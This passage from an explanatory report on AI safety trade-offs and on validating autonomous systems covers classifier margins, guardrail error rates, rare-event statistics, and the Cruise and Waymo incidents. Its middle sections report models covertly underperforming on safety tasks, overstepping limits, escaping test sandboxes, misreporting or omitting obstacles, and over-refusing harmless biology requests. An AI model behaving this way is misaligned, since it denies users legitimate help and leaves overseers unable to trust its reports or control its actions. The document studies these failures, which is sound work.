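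Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. The margin for Fable 5 was the largest the company had used. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that stopped one reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that harmless coding and debugging requests would trigger it more often, but did not say how much more often.

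Anthropic set the widest safety margin in biology. When Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all biology questions, because research on a vaccine or drug can require the same dangerous material as a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts and retrained the classifier. In August, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

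The newest figures are for Fable 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocked about 55 percent less than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent. If nearly all the blocks were of these two kinds, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

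Blocks still affect professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compares scores on a test of multistep professional assignments. The leaderboard excluded nine of the 122 tasks from Fable 5.2's score because a fallback model had worked on them. The published score therefore doesn't reflect the loss to a customer with one of those tasks, who would have received the weaker model's work.

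### Hidden limits

Fable 5 also launched with limits on helping people develop advanced AI, because Anthropic worried about speeding up the field. Unlike the other limits, these took effect without notice to the user. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and the company reversed the policy within days, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

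Anthropic's explanation for making a safeguard invisible, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, sets out a real trade-off. Users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Even if an invisible safeguard rarely blocks harmless requests, users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard limited it, and they can't appeal against a block they don't know about.

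A model can also withhold help without openly refusing, even when nobody intended it to. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and 16 percent under the capability framing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who suggests that the model treats the safety tasks as suspicious but doesn't openly refuse them. If so, counting open refusals understates how often a model withholds help.

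### One model, several sets of limits

A single safety threshold for all users has to suit both a hospital laboratory and an anonymous stranger. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead offered its most capable public model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos only for organisations that pass a check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions are again the same underlying model with different safeguards.

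| Who is asking | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Any customer | Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 answers high-risk cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers most biology research requests |
| Organisations approved for cybersecurity or life sciences | Mythos 5.2, with looser limits for that work |
| Business customers without that approval | Mythos 5.2 only inside a product that scans code for weaknesses |

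In the formula, checking who the customer is lowers p. A request to test a network for weaknesses is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a security firm that has proved its identity, so the same threshold allows it. This helps both sides of the trade-off without improving the classifier. The code scanner restricts what people can do with the model instead of checking who they are.

OpenAI has similar tiers. It planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Limits are stricter for younger users, and OpenAI now tests ChatGPT separately against safety standards for under-18s.

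Tiered access has its own drawbacks. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Independent researchers may also find it harder to pass checks designed for organisations. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry, whereas broad access lets defenders keep pace with attackers. But broad access helps defenders much less than he assumes when the cybersecurity functions are blocked.

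### Agents that do too much

For an agent, the main trade-off is between finishing the job and staying within what the user authorised. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. It then built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could overstep its limits to make progress. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in deployment, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

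The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, gave up less easily on hard tasks. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within the scope of its task against letting it push through obstacles (interview relayed in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

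OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

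An omission can leave the user unable to supervise an agent, even though it seems minor compared with an unauthorised action. A user who reads that a report is finished, but not that the agent never found the sales figures, has no reason to check it.

Anthropic's comparable test puts the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that staff have deliberately weakened. Most of the roughly 1,800 tasks can be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so a model that respects the boundary fails them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of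 test awareness than its predecessor.

### Error rates for a guardrail at Uber

Companies that build agents on these models often add their own checks. Uber has published unusually complete error rates for a guardrail that approves or blocks an agent's inputs and outputs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions on about 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, team chat, banking and travel. The messages the guardrail should block included attacks and harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking the banking assistant to book a flight.

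| What the guardrail has to go on | Bad messages let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted tasks | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after a study of its errors | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden tasks | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both kinds of list | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The first three rows show that a clearer statement of the agent's job cut misses by four-fifths without adding wrong blocks. Changing the threshold on the original version could not have achieved both. The list of forbidden tasks did badly because it caught only 15 percent of requests that were merely out of scope, though it caught 87 percent of attacks.

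In the last row, using both lists stops 2.7 more of every hundred bad messages than the revised list alone, but it also blocks 4.6 more of every hundred legitimate ones. Pal and colleagues prefer the revised list because its overall accuracy is higher, but accuracy counts both errors as equally bad. If good and bad messages were equally common, using both lists would be better whenever missing a bad message did more than 1.7 times the damage of blocking a legitimate one. That could easily be true for a bank transfer. In live traffic, however, legitimate messages far outnumber bad ones, so the ratio would have to be much higher.

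Uber also gave up some safety for speed. The agent can't proceed until the guardrail responds, and Uber wanted that to take less than 100 milliseconds. In an earlier comparison on one of the company's own agents, the model Uber chose let through 15 percent of a set of attacks and typically took 95 milliseconds. A slower model let through 7 percent but took 150 milliseconds. Much smaller models also stopped more of the attacks than the chosen model, but the smallest blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

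Uber reports that the deployed guardrail has an error rate of under 1 percent for wrongly blocking content and under 2 percent for wrongly allowing it. The guardrail checks the user's message and the agent's final reply but not the steps in between. If an agent makes a wrong payment and then writes a polite confirmation, the guardrail can block the confirmation but not the payment.

### Who draws the line

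Staff at the AI company make most of these decisions. They write the rules for training, the constitution for the classifiers and the tests for a release. Some of this material is public. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a framework that balances safety, user freedom and accountability. The document ranks OpenAI's rules first, followed by a developer's instructions and then a user's. Outsiders can use such a document to compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated intention, but it doesn't give the rate of wrong refusals or missed harm that the company will accept.

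For the gravest risks, companies have safety frameworks that set capability levels for triggering stronger safeguards. They can still release a model that reaches one of these levels. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released after judging that it met the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and the company responded with heavier monitoring. Companies have a lot of discretion in judging whether a model has reached a level. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a line. He accepts Anthropic's conclusion on biology but rejects its conclusion on how much the model can speed up AI research.

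Business customers set the balance between helpfulness and harm within the limits the AI company allows. At Uber, each agent has its own lists, and a person has to approve every change before it takes effect. OpenAI's advice to developers, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, includes sample instructions for how often an agent should interrupt. Under these instructions, the agent should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but stop if the scope changes greatly or it gets stuck, and before doing anything destructive. A developer who wants fewer interruptions can loosen the instructions, and the people whose files the agent edits may never see them.

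Governments have mostly regulated companies' safety procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers notes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Six companies agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither measure specifies how often a model may refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

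The US government has directly overruled a company's judgement at least once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, it imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic tested weaker models already on sale and found that they could do everything in Amazon's report. In the company's view, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, but the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

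### Too many refusals or too few?

People have long complained that models refuse too much. Hyperdimensional's *Heiliger Dankgesang*, an essay on Claude, recalls that early versions refused mundane requests in a scolding tone, but says this had become much less common by late 2025. Fable 5 revived the complaint. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found its filters "quite sensitive", though within Anthropic's rights, and Anthropic itself called them stricter than ideal.

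*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well three Claude models screened 844 biological sequences for danger. Some of the sequences were toxins and others were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent and 7 percent, respectively. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, so Sonnet refused many more harmless sequences with little or no detectable gain in caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Even the refusals of toxins were partly failures in this setting, because the models were supposed to identify dangerous sequences and a refusal doesn't establish that the model recognised one.

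The opposite complaint is that competition loosens limits. Boehm called the release of Fable 5 at least partly "competitive, plain and simple". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model at its third safety level without first fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise and that its current framework did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. The reply is accurate on these points, but it also confirms that a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment before it becomes inconvenient.

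Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI abandoned a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra while a rival's models were selling well. Anthropic chose to block broadly rather than delay Fable 5, so the hurry to release it made its filters stricter. Commercial pressure seems to affect the release date more than the threshold, at least at first.

Companies later face pressure to relax the threshold, when paying customers complain about wrong refusals. Anthropic has since cut Fable's blocks sharply and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. That is plausible, because Uber's figures show that a clearer boundary can reduce one error without increasing the other. But a company that had only relaxed its threshold would report the same fall in blocks. An outsider would need the rate of missed harm on the same test before and after each change to tell which had happened.

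## How are violations detected, and what does a clean record prove?

How much a clean record proves depends on how a violation could have been missed. A plant that reports no violations for a year may have had none, but it may also have had a faulty sensor or operated for too few days for a rare failure to occur.

### Instruments that miss the violation

If a temperature sensor sticks at 44°F, the software records a reading below its 45°F limit every five minutes, however warm the water gets. A drifting sensor is harder to notice because its readings still rise and fall. A second sensor can reveal the error, as in the cooling plant where two sensors disagreed by 2°F.

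A "silent failure", in Or's terminology, occurs when a machine keeps running normally while acting on a false picture of the world. The term also covers any action that the software approves without enough evidence, even if no harm follows. The warehouse robot described earlier would fail silently if it drove past the floor it had confirmed was clear, even if it hit nothing. Counting these approvals gives earlier warning than counting collisions, because the approvals are likely to be much more common. But this requires logging the evidence available at each decision, as well as the action and its result.

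A working instrument can also measure the wrong thing. Complaint counts leave out people who stop using a service without complaining, and police records leave out crashes that nobody reports. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) puts reported injuries on American roads at 77 per 100 million miles and the likely total at 103. For crashes, it gives 190 reported and a likely total of 382.

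The operator learns of other harms late, or only from outsiders. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Delay alone can make a new release look safe. If about 3 percent of outstanding reports arrive each day, only about a tenth of the harms from a release's first week will have been reported by the end of that week.

### The rule of three

Even perfect instruments can't record a failure that hasn't happened yet. Suppose each trial has the same small chance p of a violation, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

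(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above about 3 percent, but not a rate of 2 percent. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) restates the rule in terms of future patients. If n patients had no bad reaction, three of the next n quite possibly could.

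The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for early 2026. At one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That is slightly more than the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. A single death would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles.

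It takes much longer to show an improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances from the rates for 2013.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

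At the mileages in the second row, a fleet that really is 20 percent better has an 80 percent chance of passing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Road testing can therefore answer questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

These calculations assume that the risk per mile stays the same and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the same assumptions behind the car industry's usual calculation. Software updates undermine the first assumption. A company that restarted its count with every release might never reach 300 million miles, but one that carries old miles over is assuming that the new release is no worse, which the test was supposed to show.

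The rule gives an upper bound, not a best estimate. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 percent. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33 percent, and another standard "neutral" starting point gives 0.17 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such starting points can give conflicting results and recommends using whatever real information is available.

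It also warns that cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an old controller had 10 violations in 1,000 days and a new one has had none in 100. Comparing the old controller's rate of 1 percent with the new one's upper bound of 3 percent favours the old controller, even though the record gives no evidence that the new one is worse. Using prior information avoids this mistake, but developers' assumptions may be too optimistic, so somebody else should check them.

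### Near misses and simulated crashes

Engineers can get evidence about safety sooner by studying near misses, which are far more common than crashes. A typical measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that near misses don't by themselves show how likely a crash is. Researchers estimate that likelihood using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

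*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers keep the encounters whose time to collision falls below a threshold, fit a curve to the most dangerous ones and extend it to zero seconds, where a crash occurs. They then scale the result up to a year. With the simplest such curve, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is

e^(−u/σ)

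where u is the threshold and σ is the average amount by which near misses fall below it. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and a fleet records 1,000 near misses. If σ is 0.20 seconds, the formula predicts about 0.55 crashes. If σ is 0.25 seconds, it predicts about 2.5. A timing error of a twentieth of a second would change the answer more than fourfold.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for two cars that brake late at a junction, but less so for a car that never detects a cyclist. Some studies have identified near misses from automated vehicles' sensor data, and a car that doesn't detect the cyclist will not record the near miss either.

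Simulation can produce the crashes themselves without hurting anyone. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary trips, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably produce none. Engineers change the simulated traffic so that the failure occurs once in a hundred trips, and count each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Now 10,000 trips produce about 100 failures, which count as 0.01 of a failure. Dividing by the 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of one in a million.

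The correction works only if engineers know how often each situation arises on real roads and their altered traffic includes the situations that cause failures. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that rare-event methods commonly use simplified random models of traffic, which can make the simulation less realistic.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) examined 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. A simulator that makes driving too easy hides real failures, and a flawed one can also produce failures that never happen on the road. Different simulators can give different results for the same driving system. Realistic camera images don't show that a simulated car brakes as it would on a real road, but only 61 of the studies reported more than one type of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy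 and safety outcomes.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods for reducing road testing and found serious shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads.

### When most alarms are false

Harmful events can also get lost among false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 to a chatbot is harmful. A detector catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A million requests give these results:

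| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Fewer than 2 percent of flagged requests are harmful, because harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The detector is still informative, since a flagged request is nearly 180 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

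Whether to block everything the detector flags depends on how serious the harm is. By the formula in the previous section, blocking is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 56 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Missing a request for weapon instructions is easily that bad, but missing a request for an insult probably isn't. For half the flagged requests to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009 percent. Raising the detector's threshold that far would usually make it miss more harmful requests.

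Human review is an alternative, but at two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need 170 hours to find the 90 harmful requests. They would see about 55 false alarms for every real one and might get used to dismissing alarms. If they wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real ones, the system would catch 72 of the 100 harmful requests, even though the detector had caught 90.

A second detector could check the flagged requests first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones. In practice the two would probably share many mistakes, because a harmless question about poisons is likely to trigger both.

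The ten missed requests are even harder to find. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged requests at random will almost certainly find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, that clean sample rules out only a harmful-request rate above 0.3 percent, so the unflagged requests could still include nearly 3,000 harmful ones. Staff can instead submit their own harmful requests and count how many the detector catches, but that tests only the kinds of harm they have thought of.

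A false alarm can itself cause a crash if a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind. Betschinske and colleagues analyse automatic emergency braking under ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. The standard's example therefore requires that false braking be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by people. If people caused one every 500,000 km, the rule of three would require about 1.5 million km of testing without any false braking. This requirement is cautious because most false braking causes no collision.

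### Judging a new policy from old records

Before a new policy controls anything, off-policy evaluation can estimate how it will perform from records of what older policies did. One approach, the direct method, trains a model on these records to predict the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Another, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The doubly robust method combines the two.

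Rawat tested all three in a simulated market in March 2026. A shop offers each of 40 successive customers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers compare the offer with the average of the shop's past discounts, so generous offers now make later customers harder to please. The test compared six candidate policies. The simulator gave the true value of each, and charging full price was best.

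The direct method then ranked the candidates using three logs of 500 runs each. One log came from a shop that chose every discount at random. Another came from a shop that usually chose the discount with the best immediate margin. The third mixed runs from seven past policies, each with its own typical discount. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. The correlation was −0.04 for the random log, −0.33 for the immediate-margin log and 0.70 for the mixed log.

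Rawat's average errors show what went wrong with the random log.

| Candidate policy | True value | Estimate from random log | Estimate from mixed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| 5% discount | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| 10% discount | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Policy trained on recorded data | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Random discounts | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Best immediate margin | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.66 |

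On average, the random log made the worst policy look better than the best one, although random choice is normally the ideal way to collect data. A shop that picks discounts at random soon has an average discount near the middle of the range. Its log contains every discount many times, but almost no customers who are used to paying full price. A full-price policy would create such customers. About 75 percent of the situations that this policy reached had lower average discounts than 99 percent of those in the random log, so the model had to extrapolate.

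In the mixed log, some past policies had kept discounts low for a whole run and others had kept them high, so the records covered the full range of customer expectations. The past policies also included close copies of four of the six candidates, an advantage that a company's log may lack. However, the estimate was also accurate for the policy trained on recorded data, which was not among the seven past policies.

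Importance sampling did badly for a different reason. If the log chose a certain discount one time in six and the new policy would choose it three times in four, that step multiplies the run's weight by 4.5. After 40 such steps the weight exceeds 10²⁶, so a few runs determine the whole estimate. For the full-price policy, the 500 runs in the random log had an effective sample size of about 1.5. The doubly robust method reached a correlation of only 0.42, even with the mixed log.

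The same weakness is more serious when a company estimates violations instead of revenue, because old logs contain so few violations. A new policy that enters dangerous situations more often than the old controller did can look safe in these estimates.

### Shadow runs, staged releases and alternation

Because old records are limited, companies also test policies on live systems. In a *shadow run*, the new policy receives live data and records what it would do, while the old controller keeps running the system. The new policy's choices aren't carried out, so they can't harm anyone, and engineers can see whether it crashes, responds too slowly or proposes forbidden settings. But they never see the effects of its choices, and the old controller still determines which situations arise. For example, if a shop that offers discounts tests a full-price policy this way, the data will come only from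 customers who expect discounts.

A *staged release* gives the new policy a small share of real decisions and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but also how much the company can learn. Suppose a service with a million requests a day gives 1 percent of them to a new policy that does harm, on average, once in 100,000 requests. The chance of seeing at least one case in the first week is about 50 percent. After full release, the policy would do harm about ten times a day.

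Some effects also change with scale. Rawat describes a bidding policy that Alibaba tested on advertisers in its search results. It raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35 percent for ten advertisers who weren't competing for the same keywords, but by only 6 percent for a thousand competing advertisers, because the policies were bidding against each other. A small trial could likewise miss a harm that depends on many copies of a policy interacting.

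Alternating the old and new controllers helps when a company can't separate two groups of users. DiDi switched whole cities between its old and new dispatching policies every three hours for two weeks, because if it had given the new policy to only half its riders, both halves would have shared the same drivers. Driver income rose by an average of 1.3 percent across five cities, with changes ranging from a 2.0 percent gain in one city to a 0.7 percent loss in another.

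When two systems alternate, each starts with whatever the other left behind, such as drivers in the wrong part of town. The cooling trials discarded the first two hours after every handover for this reason, but in a three-hour period that would lose two-thirds of the data. Alternation also makes it impossible to tell which controller caused a slow harm, such as wear on a pump.

### What a statistical certificate guarantees

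A *high-confidence test* approves a policy only if its estimated cost plus a margin for error stays within the limit. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that some formulas for this margin work for any pattern of results and for samples of any size. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. If each of n independent runs has a cost between 0 and b, then with 95 percent confidence

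true average ≤ measured average + b × √(3/(2n))

The 3 has the same source as the 3 in the rule of three. With 10,000 runs and costs of either 0 or 1, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. For a clean record, the rule of three gives 0.03 percent, because it uses the fact that no run had a violation. If the costs come from old logs with importance weights as high as 100, b rises to 100 and the margin exceeds 100 percent, so the test can't approve any policy. If twenty policies that are each slightly over the limit are tested on the same log, one could pass by luck.

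*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the margin according to how wrong earlier predictions were. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that describes the conditions the policy must handle. In the experiments, these were 70 percent normal operation and 30 percent stress. A policy counts as unsafe if it performs badly in more than 5 percent of simulated scenarios drawn from that contract.

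The team trained about 500 policies, found out which were unsafe, and measured how far a separate model had underestimated the danger of each. They set the margin so that it covered 90 percent of these errors. A new policy then gets one of three answers:

- Deploy it if its predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5 percent.
- Reject it if its predicted risk alone is above 5 percent.
- Otherwise abstain and keep the conventional controller.

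With a margin of 2 percentage points, the system deploys a policy with a predicted risk of 2 percent, rejects one with 7 percent, and abstains on one with 4 percent.

The method guarantees that at most 10 percent of the policies it tests will be both unsafe and deployed. If only 9 percent of the tested policies were unsafe, the method could deploy every policy and still satisfy the guarantee. If it deployed only a quarter of the tested policies, up to 40 percent of the deployed ones could be unsafe. The guarantee is also an average over many policies, so it doesn't give the risk of any particular one.

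The measured results were better than the guarantee. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. The system gave a definite answer for 88.6 percent of policies. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4 percent.

The guarantee depends on the new policy being a typical member of the group used to set the margin. An operator who trains fifty policies and submits the best-scoring one breaks this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate the guarantee. Real conditions must also match the contract. When they differed by 10 percent, 7.2 percent of deployments were unsafe, and when they differed by 30 percent, 19.4 percent were. Recalculating the margin regularly reduced the 19.4 percent to 9.2 percent.

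An operator can recalculate only after noticing that conditions have changed, which again requires working sensors and data from the real plant. Jang and colleagues also recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode. They haven't yet tested the certificate on a working plant.

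## What happens after a limit is broken?

After someone finds a violation, the operator must decide whether to keep the policy running. Stopping it gives up its benefits, while leaving it unchanged risks another violation. Most responses fall between these two, and operators often have to choose a response before they know the cause.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

| Response | Example | Cost in performance |
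|---|---|---|
| Tolerate and log | A room is slightly too warm for five minutes | None, but the harm may recur |
| Correct the action | A safety filter slows a robot near a person | Some reward on each corrected step |
| Hand control back | The old controller took over in the cooling trials after a large enough breach | The savings until the policy returns |
| Roll back the software | OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users | Anything the new version did better |
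| Restrict operation | Waymo cut back its freeway driving in 2026 | The trips it no longer offers |
| Recall | Waymo updated its software for school buses in 2025 | Little, if the fix is a download |
| Suspend the service | California stopped Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 | The whole benefit |

A recall can disrupt a robotaxi service less than a restriction does. It is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which the company can often install overnight. If no remedy exists yet, the company can restrict driving until it has one. In 2026, according to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for a fault that let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Another fault let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and NHTSA records that every affected car had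 these interim changes by 20 April.

A rollback works only if the older version lacked the fault, which engineers may not know on the first day.

### Choosing a trigger

Some breaches justify stopping the system after a single case. For smaller ones, the operator needs to set a threshold, and a low threshold causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a fleet breaks a minor traffic rule twice a week on average, which its owner accepts. If the threshold is five violations in a week, the fleet will stop by chance about once every 19 weeks. With a threshold of seven, that happens about once every four years. But if a bad update raises the true rate to six a week, a threshold of seven takes 2.5 weeks on average to catch it, compared with 1.4 weeks for a threshold of five.

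The operator also has to decide who may stop the system and who may restart it. It makes sense to let more people stop it than restart it, since an unnecessary stop usually does less damage than a premature restart. In the cooling trials, for example, the developers could switch the policy off but not back on.

Restarting a stopped system is hard to justify because it produces no new evidence while it is stopped. If a self-driving system had a fault once in 10,000 trips, then by the rule of three the operator needs about 30,000 clean trips to show that the rate has fallen. The operator has to get them from simulation, supervised driving, or a partial restart that exposes some people to the risk.

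### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started its routine for pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet and worsened her injuries.

Cruise staff met with California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging.

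On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete reporting. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. Some cars returned to the road in 2024 with safety drivers, but on 10 December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason.

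Cruise had a remedy for the software fault within weeks, but its failure to disclose information was harder to repair because the DMV needed evidence from Cruise to judge whether the cars could safely return to the road.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–2026

Drivers in Texas and Georgia generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

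The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check the cameras on its buses. Its drivers had reported nothing, an official says in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

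Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so old software may explain some of the five.

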